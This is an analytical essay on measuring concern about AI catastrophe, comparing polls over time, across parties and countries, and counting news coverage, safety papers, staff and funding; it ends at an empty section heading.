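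The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania tested how settled people's views are by surveying mostly the same people twice, about four months apart. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.64 between first and second answers about AI's effect on the US over the next ten years. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answers kept exactly the same pattern, and 0 would mean that the first answers were no help in predicting the second. Many people must therefore have changed their answers, even though the share who expected a negative effect fell only from 42% to 39%. This doesn't make the answers worthless, because the correlation was similar (0.66) for how often people said they had used AI in the past month, which they presumably have some idea of. The centre did not ask about extinction, and views about it may be less stable because it is further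 from everyday experience.

Campaign groups can write questions that lead people towards an answer. In June 2026 the advocacy group AIPI (2026) asked about letting government experts test the most advanced AI models before release. It first told respondents that the government was already working with AI companies on this, then that the tests would look for risks such as cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, and then what supporters say. Even if the opponents' case is just as long, people answer after being reminded of bioweapons. The result is a good guide to how voters would respond to a campaign that made this case, but it doesn't reliably show what they thought before the poll.

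Ignoring such polls altogether would be a mistake. Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found 86% support for independent safety standards with a question that mentioned a drawback and didn't mention weapons. High support for AI safety rules therefore doesn't depend on advocates' wording. The boldest claims about the Politico poll came from headlines, not from the people who paid for it or wrote the questions.

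### More alarm than experts, but lower odds

The public is more negative about AI than AI researchers are. In YouGov's 2025 poll, 36% of Americans thought the drawbacks of AI outweighed the benefits and 25% thought the opposite. In the University College London survey of AI researchers, only 9% thought the risks outweighed the benefits. The two surveys worded the question slightly differently, but that is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

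The college graduates in Karger's study gave a median chance of 2% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, slightly below the 3% from AI experts in the forecasting tournament. The superforecasters' estimate was much lower than either. ESPAI's respondents gave 5% in answer to a broader question. College graduates aren't typical of the whole public, but these results give no sign that the public's greater alarm comes from a higher estimate of the chance of extinction.

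Much of the public's alarm about AI is about harms other than extinction. In Annenberg's surveys, 69% of Americans expected AI to have a negative effect on privacy over the next ten years, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Someone with these worries may well say that AI is moving too fast and that its risks concern them, yet put the chance of extinction at 1%. An AI researcher who expects great benefits may be much more optimistic about AI overall and still put the chance at 5%.

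The comparison of odds is also less reliable than the comparison of attitudes, because Karger's team tested the "1 in X" format only on the public. If the experts' estimates fell just as far in that format, the two groups would still be close together, but if they stayed at 3%, the experts' odds would be almost a million times higher than the public's, even though the experts sound much less worried about AI.

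## Comparing public concern over time, between parties and between countries

A difference between two polls is good evidence that opinion has changed only if the same pollster asked the same question of the same kind of sample in the same way (online, by telephone or in person). Few questions about AI have been repeated this way. Our World in Data, a website that charts long-run trends, notes that most surveys of opinion on AI cover a single point in time.

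Polls can be hard to compare even when their wording is identical. In early April 2023, 69% of Americans told YouGov they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, in a question that described the Future of Life Institute's letter. About a week later, YouGov asked a random third of a new sample the same question, and 61% supported a pause. Another third got the question without the description of the letter (57%), and the rest also read what the letter's critics said (60%). Support therefore differed by at most four points between the three wordings, but fell by eight points in a week on the same wording. The second poll had a different question order, and the letter was no longer fresh news.

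### One question from 2023 to 2026

The most useful series of polls on AI catastrophe begins with YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), which asked 20,810 American adults about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov has since repeated the question online with smaller samples, mostly of about 1,100 people. The figures below come from YouGov for November 2023, the trade site MarketingProfs for 2024, YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026).

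| Poll | President | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | Biden | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | Biden | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | Biden | 43% |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | Biden, after Trump's election | 36% |
| March 2025 | Trump | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | Trump | 43% |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | Trump | 45% |

Concern fell and then recovered, so the trend depends on the starting date. In spring 2026, concern was nine points higher than in late 2024 but one point lower than in April 2023. The nine-point rise is probably real. Each of the recent polls has a margin of error of about four points, so the margin for the difference between two of them is roughly 5.7 points (4 × √2), which is smaller than the rise. The one-point fall could easily be due to chance.

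The two polls from April 2023 partly test whether question order affects the result. In the first, people had just answered a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". In the second, YouGov dropped that question, also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say first that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. Both polls found 46%. YouGov made several changes at once, so some of their effects may have cancelled out, but the result doesn't seem to depend much on the questions around it.

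The level of concern is harder to interpret than the trend. In the second April poll, 25% of people were concerned about an alien invasion ending humanity, which suggests that some people will say they are "somewhat concerned" about almost anything a pollster lists. If this habit is stable, it inflates measured concern by a similar amount in every poll and has little effect on the changes between polls.

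The total can also stay steady while concern changes a lot within groups. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of people aged 65 and over. In spring 2026, the shares were 43% and 44%. The exact changes are uncertain because the age groups are small and the first poll had the extra filter, but the gap seems to have closed while the total barely moved.

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that young people's concern about AI in daily life had kept rising, along with their worry about jobs. Using Pew's question as a substitute for YouGov's would therefore give the wrong direction of change for this age group.

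### A rise among liberals

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who were concerned rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. These figures aren't enough to calculate the overall share for September, which also depends on moderates and people who choose no label.

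The share of all adults who are concerned could rise because of one group. Suppose 30% of adults are liberals, 35% are conservatives and 35% are neither, and that 42% of those who are neither are concerned in both years.

| | Share of adults | Concerned, 2023 | Concerned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 30% | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 35% | 45% | 44% |
| Neither | 35% | 42% | 42% |
| Everyone | 100% | 43% | 48% |

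The headline "Americans are growing more worried about AI" would be accurate, but 70% of the public would have hardly moved.

The group of people who call themselves liberal also changed somewhat between 2023 and 2026. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 adults call themselves liberal, and 126 of those 300 (42%) are concerned. If 100 concerned moderates start calling themselves liberal, 226 of 400 liberals (57%) will be concerned, although nobody has changed their mind about AI. YouGov guards against a similar problem with parties by weighting its samples to the party people chose at an earlier date, but its list of weights for spring 2026 doesn't include ideology. A shift that large in three years is unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the 19 points.

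It is unclear when the gap opened. In spring 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans were concerned, a difference well within the margin of error for groups of 300 to 400 people. Republicans were also more likely to say they weren't sure, and among people who gave an opinion, the shares were 59% and 58%. Either the gap opened later, or it is larger between liberals and conservatives than between the parties, since many people with strong ideological views call themselves independents.

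Combining results from different questions would show a different trend. A few weeks before the spring poll, YouGov asked about any technology ending the human race, and 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. Putting the two results in one chart would make the partisan gap appear to have halved in about a month.

### Four explanations for the gap

People may worry less about a powerful technology when their own side is in charge of regulating it. Responses to Pew's question about daily life fit this idea. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), a repost of Pew's text, says Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited since 2021, but by June 2025, under Trump, the two were nearly level at 50% and 51%. YouGov's results fit only in part, because liberals became more concerned after Trump returned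 to office but conservatives did not become less concerned. Democrats and Republicans were also still close together in spring 2026, more than a year into his term. Having a Republican president may have made liberals more receptive to bad news about AI, but it doesn't seem to have been enough on its own.

Distrust of technology companies is too widespread to explain much of the gap. A Quinnipiac University poll found in September 2026 that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Even if liberals were 30% of the public and all of them distrusted these leaders, 63% of everyone else would have to distrust them too. Distrust could still have grown faster among liberals, which a single poll can't show.

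Liberals might also have turned against AI because of data centres, which use a lot of electricity. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49% to 61% in four months, reaching 69% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. But the share of people who expected AI to harm the country fell slightly over the same months, which suggests that this opposition hadn't spread to AI as a whole. Environmental worry about AI also isn't especially partisan. *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, EPIC, reports a 13-point gap between Democrats and Republicans, smaller than for any other industry in the survey. However, Annenberg's second survey ended in July, so it can't rule out a later effect.

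The last explanation is that people take cues from politicians they support. Trump has argued against slowing AI development because he thinks China would gain an advantage, and his voters may have concluded that the danger is exaggerated. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found in late September that 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

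But many Republicans don't seem to have noticed the cue. In *Trump and AI*, only 42% of them thought Trump put innovation ahead of safety, while 28% thought the opposite and 30% weren't sure. Asked for their own priority, 73% chose safety. The share of Republicans who said there was too little regulation of AI went from 53% to 58% between the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys in 2026.

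Trump's position may still have stopped conservatives from becoming more worried. If alarming news would otherwise have raised concern in both groups, a reassuring president could have kept the conservative figure at 44%. A poll can't show what would have happened without him, but researchers could test his influence more directly by showing a random half of a group of Republicans a statement of his views before asking the whole group how concerned they are. Political cues fit the pattern best of the four explanations, because they would produce a gap that opens once politicians take sides, but the evidence is only circumstantial.

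### Why policy support crosses party lines

Most questions about AI are partisan only in the sense that support is higher in one party than in the other, not in the sense that majorities of the two parties are on opposite sides.

| Answer, in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risks of AI are very serious (September) | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast (September) | about 75% | about 50% | Fortune |
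| There is too little regulation of AI (June–July) | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| Safety is a higher priority than innovation (September) | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |

The gap between the parties on regulation is 22 points, wider than the 17-point gap between liberals and conservatives on extinction, but most Republicans still want more regulation. Most people in both parties also told AP-NORC that it was important for the government to keep AI under human control.

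People can want safety rules without fearing extinction. If the Republicans polled about safety and the conservatives in YouGov's September poll were the same group, at least 29% of them (73 minus 44) would put safety first without being concerned that AI will end humanity. They might be thinking of fraud, their children or their privacy, or they might think that a small risk justifies a modest precaution.

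Worry about jobs follows the same pattern. In another release on its early 2026 survey, the Annenberg Public Policy Center reports that 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans were worried about losing work to AI. But most people in both parties told AP-NORC that the government should make protecting workers a priority, since someone who feels secure in their own job can still want protection for others.

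Republicans and Democrats disagree more about what to give up for AI safety than about whether they want it. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites the Politico poll's finding that many people who recognise serious risks, particularly Trump's voters, also want to stay ahead of China. Fortune likewise reported that Republicans were more likely than Democrats to consider economic growth and competition with China highly important.

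Voters hadn't settled on which party to trust with AI either, which may have helped keep policy from dividing them. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported on 15 September that Republicans had a small lead on the issue in a New York Times/Siena poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a significant lead. The two pollsters used different questions and samples, so their results don't show that opinion shifted during that week. If voters come to clearly trust one party more on AI, supporters of the other may start to oppose rules they now favour.

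### Comparing countries

A comparison between countries has to meet the same conditions as a trend, and the pollster usually has to translate the question as well. Even Britain and the United States, which share a language and a pollster, are hard to compare. In September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asked people in Britain whether human extinction from AI was a realistic or unrealistic prospect. The American series asks how concerned people are. Someone might think extinction is realistic but too distant to worry about, or unrealistic but terrible enough to worry about anyway, so the two results don't show which country is more concerned.

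Trends within a country are safer to interpret than comparisons between countries. YouGov (2023) reported that the share of Britons who saw AI as a top threat to human survival rose suddenly by ten points after six years of tracking. This is good evidence that AI became more salient in Britain that year. It doesn't show that Britons were more worried than Americans, who were asked a different question and whose concern fell slightly between April and November 2023.

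Translation is another problem because the English word "concerned" can mean either worried or interested. A Chinese translator might choose 担心, which means to worry, or 关注, which means to follow something closely. People who enjoy reading about AI but aren't afraid of it would say yes to a question that used the second word. Pollsters can have a second translator put the question back into English, which catches some of these differences.

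Online samples are less representative in countries where many people have no internet access, because the people who answer are more urban and better educated than the rest. In YouGov's spring 2026 poll of Americans, 42% of graduates thought AI would be good for society, compared with 25% of people without a degree. The difference was much smaller on extinction, which concerned 43% of graduates and 46% of people without a degree. If education had a similar effect in other countries, a sample with too many graduates would make a country look more enthusiastic about AI than it is, but would change its apparent concern about extinction much less.

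People in different countries also use answer scales differently. In some, people avoid strong answers, while in others they tend to agree with the interviewer. One remedy is to ask about several dangers and compare their order and the gaps between them. Suppose 60% of people in one country are concerned about AI ending humanity and 55% about aliens, while in another the shares are 45% and 15%. The first country has the higher figure for AI, but people in the second distinguish much more clearly between AI and a threat that few take seriously. For the same reason, the higher risk estimates from AI researchers who studied in Asia don't show what the public there thinks.

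Experience with AI can reverse how two countries rank on concern. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never did. In June 2025, however, YouGov found that 27% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be bad for society, compared with 47% of all Americans. Weekly users were about a third of the public, so about 56% of everyone else must have expected this.

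In two hypothetical countries, users and non-users think exactly as they did in those American polls, but 70% of people use AI regularly in country A and only 20% do in country B.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI regularly | 70% | 20% |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 55% | 42% |
| Expect AI to be bad for society | 36% | 50% |

Country A is more worried about extinction, but country B is more negative about AI. The example is simplified, since it combines two polls that define regular users differently and ignores occasional users. But it shows why a survey of how nervous or excited people in different countries are about AI can't be used to compare their concern about catastrophe. A newspaper that saw only one of the last two rows would call B the more fearful country if it saw the bottom row, and A if it saw the row above.

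## Counting news coverage, papers, staff and money

Publicity and research don't have to rise together, so they need separate counts. By March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* appeared, public talk of extinction seemed to have faded since its peak in 2023. Six months later, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought it back. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, the share of papers on AI safety at three leading machine learning conferences rose from 1.5% in 2023 to 8.3% in 2026.

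### News coverage and searches

Anyone who counts articles about human extinction from AI has to choose the outlets, the search terms and a rule for deciding what an article is about. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, began with 1.2 million English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that mentioned at least one of 41 AI keywords. They kept those from national news outlets with a rating for political bias, which left about 163,000. Because of paywalls and dead links, they could download only 42,853 of these. They used GPT-4o, a language model, to identify the 16,312 articles that reported a harm or risk from AI and to sort those harms and risks into categories. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of these articles, compared with 50.6% for societal risks such as job losses and political deception.

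That 7.24% is about 1,180 articles, or only 2.8% of all the AI articles the team downloaded. Either percentage is correct if the writer names the denominator. The category is fairly wide, covering both the end of the human race and a loss of control that leads to war. GPT-4o put about 15% of harms in a plainly wrong category, based on a sample of 1,060 that two people had also labelled.

A looser rule gives a much higher figure. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of AI articles using the language of danger rose from 37.7% before ChatGPT's release to 44.8% afterwards. Words such as "risk", "harm" and "safe" count as language of danger, so an article about whether a chatbot is safe for children could be counted. The study is good evidence that coverage became more cautious, but it can't show how much of that caution was about extinction.

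Neither count covers both of the periods when extinction was most visible. Wallace-Wells (2024), in *How long will AI's 'slop' era last?*, was already looking back on the spring of 2023 as "the season of A.I. doom". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (September 2026) described an "online panic" among people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Politicians also reacted faster than they had to earlier warnings. Lichtenberg reports that within about two days Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" and a former British Treasury minister had called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

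The second peak looks bigger judging by the views of Coxon's post, but there is no common scale for comparing the two, so their dates are more reliable than their sizes. The 2023 warnings reached many people through newspapers and television, which don't publish a view count for each story. X counts a view when a post appears on a screen, so one person can produce several views without reading the post.

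Google Trends has search data for both periods, but it gives no absolute numbers. As Assertive Media's *Could query fan-outs impact Google Trends demand data* explains, Google Trends sets the highest point on the chart to 100 and scales everything else to match. Suppose searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, then reached four times that level in September 2026. A screenshot from 2024 would show 100 for May 2023, while one from late 2026 would show 25 for the same month.

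Search interest can also jump for no obvious reason. *Why did interest in AI risk and AI safety spike in June* describes a sharp rise in searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" that began on 5 June 2025 and ended abruptly on 2 August. One reader suggested that a European Commission consultation caused it, but the consultation opened on 6 June, after the rise had begun. Public interest rarely stops overnight, so automated searches or a change in Google's data seem more likely. Assertive Media, a marketing agency, suspects that AI tools now inflate the figures by running searches themselves, though it bases this on the chart for a single term, "seo".

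### Deciding what counts as a safety paper

Counting AI safety papers is harder than counting articles about extinction, because researchers don't agree on what AI safety is. Keywords alone are unreliable because, as Silva (2026) points out in *Whose Safety?*, "alignment" can mean lining up two images and "bias" can be a statistical term. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, therefore used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords only as a first filter, then had a language model judge the papers that passed.

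The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, trained its own classifier. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes the steps. Staff labelled some articles by hand, then wrote rules based on keywords and other clues. They kept the rules that were right about at least 74% of the articles they flagged, used them to label a much larger set, and trained the classifier on that set.

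Researchers can also group papers that cite one another and then look at what each group is about, which catches papers that don't use the expected words. In citation maps, most research classed as safety has little to do with extinction. The notable safety groups in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* included algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University centre behind ETO, put its group on "AI Risks and Futures" in an appendix.

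| Count | Where it looks | Robustness and fairness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | English-language AI articles worldwide, 2018–2023 | Both count as safety | About 45,000 articles, 2% of AI research |
| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Robustness is safety, fairness is ethics | 6,442 safety and ethics papers, split almost evenly |
| Silva | 10 conferences, 2020–2025 | Fairness is ethics, and robustness is safety only for language models and AI agents | 0.5% of papers in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
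| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | 3 conferences, 2019–2026 | Fairness and general reliability have their own classes | 0.3% of papers in 2019, 8.3% in 2026 |

ETO has the broadest definition but the smallest share because its denominator includes AI articles from everywhere, not just those at a few leading conferences.

ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports that AI safety research grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, to slightly more than four times its earlier level. Yet its share of AI research was about 2%, the same as in ETO's previous analysis, because the rest of the field was growing too. Suppose 200 of 10,000 AI papers are about safety, a share of 2%. If safety papers grow fourfold, to 800, while all AI papers grow threefold, to 30,000, the share rises to 2.7%. A headline could truthfully report that safety research had grown by 300%, although its share of the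 field had grown by only a third.

At the three conferences in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, safety papers rose 111-fold, from 9 in 2019 to 999 in 2026. Accepted papers rose about 4.4-fold, so growth in the field explains only part of the increase. Safety's share of papers rose about 25-fold. The 2026 figures don't yet include NeurIPS. The biggest change came between 2023 and 2024, when safety papers went from 101 to 370.

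The definition matters a great deal for the trend, as Silva's counts show:

| What counts | 2020 | 2025 | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, narrowly defined | 34 papers (0.5%) | 1,282 papers (6.4%) | 13-fold |
| Ethics, including fairness and privacy | 318 papers (4.6%) | 1,213 papers (6.0%) | 1.3-fold |
| Both | 352 papers (5.1%) | 2,495 papers (12.4%) | 2.4-fold |

If fairness counts as safety, the field was already sizeable in 2020 and has since more than doubled its share, but without fairness it barely existed then and has grown extremely fast.

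Whether robustness, meaning how well a system copes with unusual or hostile inputs, counts as safety makes a similar difference. Silva checked how her own classifier had sorted 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety. It had put 27% in safety, 31% in a class for reliability and explanation, 10% in ethics, and 32% in general machine learning, often because they used a word like "safe" in a different technical sense. The two studies agreed much more about ethics, where 81% of the papers matched.

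ETO defines AI safety so broadly that its rankings can look strange to anyone who associates the term with extinction. ETO's *AI safety*, a data page for 2019 to 2024, lists the engineering company Robert Bosch among the ten companies with the most safety articles, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The definition would include research on keeping a car's cameras working in fog but exclude an article on how AI might eventually destabilise governments, because ETO counts only side effects that follow directly from a system's actions.

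The page also reports that the number of safety articles grew by 66% in the United States, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. The articles cover many subjects besides AI catastrophe, and a country that published few in 2019 can have a large percentage increase without publishing many more, so these figures don't show that fear of it spread fastest in India.

### How many safety papers are about catastrophe

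Even the narrow definitions include a lot of work that isn't obviously about catastrophe. In Silva's count, 72% of safety papers concern interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or alignment training. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers, or 1.3%, are mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or control (limiting what an untrustworthy AI can do). *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* has 101 papers under the same four labels, or 4.3% of its total. The difference comes partly from the conferences and years each study covers, and partly from how its classifier sorted papers.

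Silva goes too far in taking her 28 papers as evidence that the field hardly studies the catastrophes it warns about. One researcher may work on interpretability because they fear losing control of AI, and another to find out why a product gives wrong answers, yet their abstracts could look nearly identical. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models were bad at it and that even people's judgements could contradict one another. The number of papers motivated by worry about extinction is therefore unknown.

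Conference counts also miss workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety work appears. This is a serious problem for measuring the size of the field, but a less serious one for measuring how mainstream it is, because papers at leading conferences have been accepted by reviewers who mostly work on other topics.

### Full-time staff

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time staff worked on AI safety that year, 600 on technical research and 500 on other work, such as policy and advocacy. The same author estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff for 2022. By these estimates, technical staff doubled in three years and non-technical staff grew fivefold.

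These numbers come from a list of organisations and a guess at how many people at each one work on safety. The comments on the earlier version, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), show how rough the guesses can be. The author cut the count for the research group Epoch from ten to four. A reader pointed out that one of the five people listed at a Cambridge centre already appeared under another organisation, and that a second didn't seem to work on safety. An error of six people in the same direction at each of 70 organisations would change the total by 420, more than the entire 2022 estimate.

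The 2025 total is probably too low. In the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, a reader wrote that it left out dozens of organisations that did at least some safety work, and the author agreed to add the ones the reader had named. Most of the uncertainty is about people inside large companies and universities. For example, a professor who supervises one safety student and five others could count as one person, a sixth of a person or nobody. When the careers group 80,000 Hours includes these people, it puts the number working on major AI risks at "several thousand", according to EA Crux Project's wiki *Safety Research & Resources*.

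The number of safety papers has grown much faster than the number of dedicated staff. Between 2022 and 2025, the estimated workforce rose 2.75-fold, while safety papers at the three conferences rose more than 15-fold, from 48 to 744. Most of the new papers seem to come from people outside the safety organisations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers (56%) had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available (16%) had one. The method misses some links, but it would have to miss a great many to account for the fall.

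### Money

Money is the hardest of these things to count, because the companies that probably spend the most disclose the least.

| Source | What is public | What outsiders have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Many individual grants | Private donations, and how much of a broad grant goes to catastrophic risk |
| Government institutes | Announced budgets | The split between catastrophic risk and other work |
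| AI companies | Published research and occasional pledges | Nearly all spending on safety |

*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found that 120 papers named Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, in their acknowledgements, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund was named in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. If Open Philanthropy changed its priorities, philanthropic spending on safety could fall steeply without anyone becoming less worried. The research itself depends less on Open Philanthropy, since those 120 papers are only about 5% of those whose text the team could check. However, acknowledgements don't show the size of a grant, and Open Philanthropy also pays for salaries and training that never appear in them.

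In 2023 Britain set aside £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, one of the bodies that governments founded around the summits. The institute also studies cyberattacks and other misuse, so not all of the money counts as spending on existential risk. An announced sum can also cover several years, which makes it look large next to another institute's annual budget.

Estimates of company spending are mostly guesswork. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling superintelligence, over four years. It didn't disclose the total, so outsiders couldn't convert the pledge into dollars, and it disbanded the team working on the problem less than a year later. A table of safety funding that included the pledge would have shown what OpenAI intended to spend, not what it spent.

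If each of the 1,100 full-time staff cost $300,000 a year, including salary, computing and overheads, the total would be $330 million. The $300,000 is an assumption, and the true average could easily be half or double that. For comparison, Lichtenberg cites a Data Center Watch tally of at least 75 data centre projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter of 2026. A year of safety work would cost about 0.25% of that $130 billion. Even 5,000 people at $300,000 each would cost $1.5 billion, or just over 1%.

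The comparison is a little unfair, because buildings and chips cost more than researchers in any field. Still, it shows that AI safety can grow and receive only a tiny fraction of what companies invest in AI.

### Why a field can grow without wider belief

Authors have reasons to label their work as safety once the term becomes popular. A team that has long studied robustness can add a sentence about aligning advanced AI to its abstract, and a classifier that reads only titles and abstracts may then count the paper as safety research. Silva guarded against this by having the model score how central safety was to each paper, which removed about a third of the candidates. The remaining papers followed almost the same upward trend, so passing mentions can't explain the growth. But the check would not catch a team that rewrote its whole abstract.

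Companies also have commercial reasons to pay for safety. A bank won't buy a chatbot that reveals its customers' details, and alignment training makes a model better at following instructions as well as less likely to cause harm. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked at papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 and found that 20% of company papers (255 of 1,272) concerned safety and reliability, compared with 14% of university papers (438 of 3,140). The company papers concentrated on alignment and testing models, with much less on governance or what happens after release. A company that didn't believe in existential risk would still have good reasons to fund this work, so the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that companies are more worried.

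Jobs and grants can also draw people into AI safety. For example, there might be funded places in the field for 10 of 1,000 doctoral students who all put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5%. If there are places for 100 students from a similar group five years later, the number of safety researchers will have risen tenfold, but the average belief will still be 5%.

A subject also attracts researchers when its problems become easier to work on. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found that safety papers have increased since 2016 and assumed that the spread of deep learning was part of the reason. Chatbots later had a similar effect. Before 2022, few people outside the large labs could study how a powerful language model misbehaves. Now a student with a laptop can try to trick one into giving dangerous instructions and have results within weeks.

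Silva's figures fit this explanation. Work on attacking, defending and constraining models went from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how very capable AI might reason and pursue goals, fell from 17.6% (about six papers) to 0.6% (about eight). The field is closely tied to worry about superintelligence, but it has no obvious commercial use and doesn't get easier when better chatbots come out. If growing fear of extinction had mainly caused the boom, agent foundations should have grown with it, unless its researchers mostly publish outside the big conferences.

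The growth in papers is still weak evidence that attitudes changed. Most of the rise in researchers' desire for more safety research had happened by the summer of 2022, before the number of papers rose sharply, so many researchers were probably ready to take up the subject once they had models to study and funding.

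## Telling a change of belief from a change in what experts say in public

In 2016 few AI researchers talked publicly about extinction, and by September 2026 some were giving their odds of it on social media. They may have come to believe the risk is greater, or they may have become more willing to state a belief they already held. The mix of people called experts may also have changed, even if no individual became more worried or more outspoken.

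| Evidence | If experts changed their minds | If they became readier to speak | If the mix of experts changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous surveys of the whole field | Stated risk rises | No change | Moves towards the newcomers' views |
| The same people's anonymous answers, years apart | Stated risk rises | No change | No change |
| The same people's public statements, years apart | More worried | More worried | No change |
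| Gap between a person's anonymous and public views | No change | Shrinks | No change |

All three could be partly true at once. The second row would best distinguish them, but nobody has published the same researchers' anonymous estimates of existential risk from two different years. The available tests are less direct.

### Why people hide what they think

Preference falsification means publicly stating a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure. The economist Timur Kuran introduced the term in the 1980s and gave his fullest account of it in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). He argues that people weigh the satisfaction of being honest against the effect on their reputation, which depends on how many others already say the same thing.

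Suppose ten researchers all privately put the risk at 10%, but differ in how many others must say so publicly before they will. One needs no others, two need two others, and the remaining seven need three, four and so on up to nine. Only the first speaks, because nobody else is willing to be second. Then one of the two who needed two others gets tenure and now needs only one. She speaks, which is enough for the next person to speak, and so on until all ten have. The number of researchers expressing concern in public has risen from one to ten, but everyone's estimate is still 10%. Kuran used an example like this to explain why the 1989 revolutions in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone.

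Pressure can also discourage experts from saying they are unconcerned. An employee who thinks the danger is tiny may prefer not to say so at a company whose chief executive warns about AI. Public statements could therefore have understated researchers' concern in 2016 and overstated it at some labs in 2026.

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many people share a view but each wrongly believes they are nearly alone in it. The term goes back to the psychologist Floyd Allport, who studied students at Syracuse University with Daniel Katz around 1930. A study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller (1993) found that Princeton students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student was. A worried AI researcher may say nothing because she thinks her colleagues would find her concern silly, and her silence helps convince a worried colleague that he is the only one.

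Publishing an anonymous survey can correct this mistake. According to AI Impacts, the paper on the first ESPAI was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017. Some researchers may have learned from it that their colleagues took the risk seriously, and become more willing to speak publicly even though their own estimates of the risk had not risen.

A survey can also test for pluralistic ignorance by having people guess their colleagues' answers. In the 2022 survey of computational linguists, in which 36% found an AI catastrophe plausible, respondents also guessed how many of their colleagues agreed with the survey's statements. They greatly overestimated how many believed that scaling up existing methods could solve almost any important problem. This shows that researchers can badly misjudge one another's views, though not that they misjudged views on catastrophe.

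### Public jokes and anonymous answers in 2016

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, published an article called *No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity*. A few months earlier, the median ESPAI respondent had anonymously put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%.

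Etzioni also had survey evidence, but it was about when superintelligence would arrive, while his title was about danger. More than nine in ten of the senior AI researchers he surveyed said it would take more than 25 years or never happen. This doesn't contradict ESPAI, whose respondents didn't expect a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence until 2061, which was 45 years away. Many of them could have given Etzioni the same answer.

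The 5% rules out the simplest account of experts changing their minds, that AI researchers saw no risk in 2016 and discovered it later. But it doesn't show that anyone was hiding their views. Ng may have meant what he said, and ESPAI's respondents were mostly other people, who may have kept quiet because no journalist asked them or because a 5% chance of something decades away didn't seem worth bringing up. Grace and colleagues told the researchers they invited in 2023 that the results would be anonymised, but had no comparison group answering under their own names.

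### Stated risk when the subject became famous

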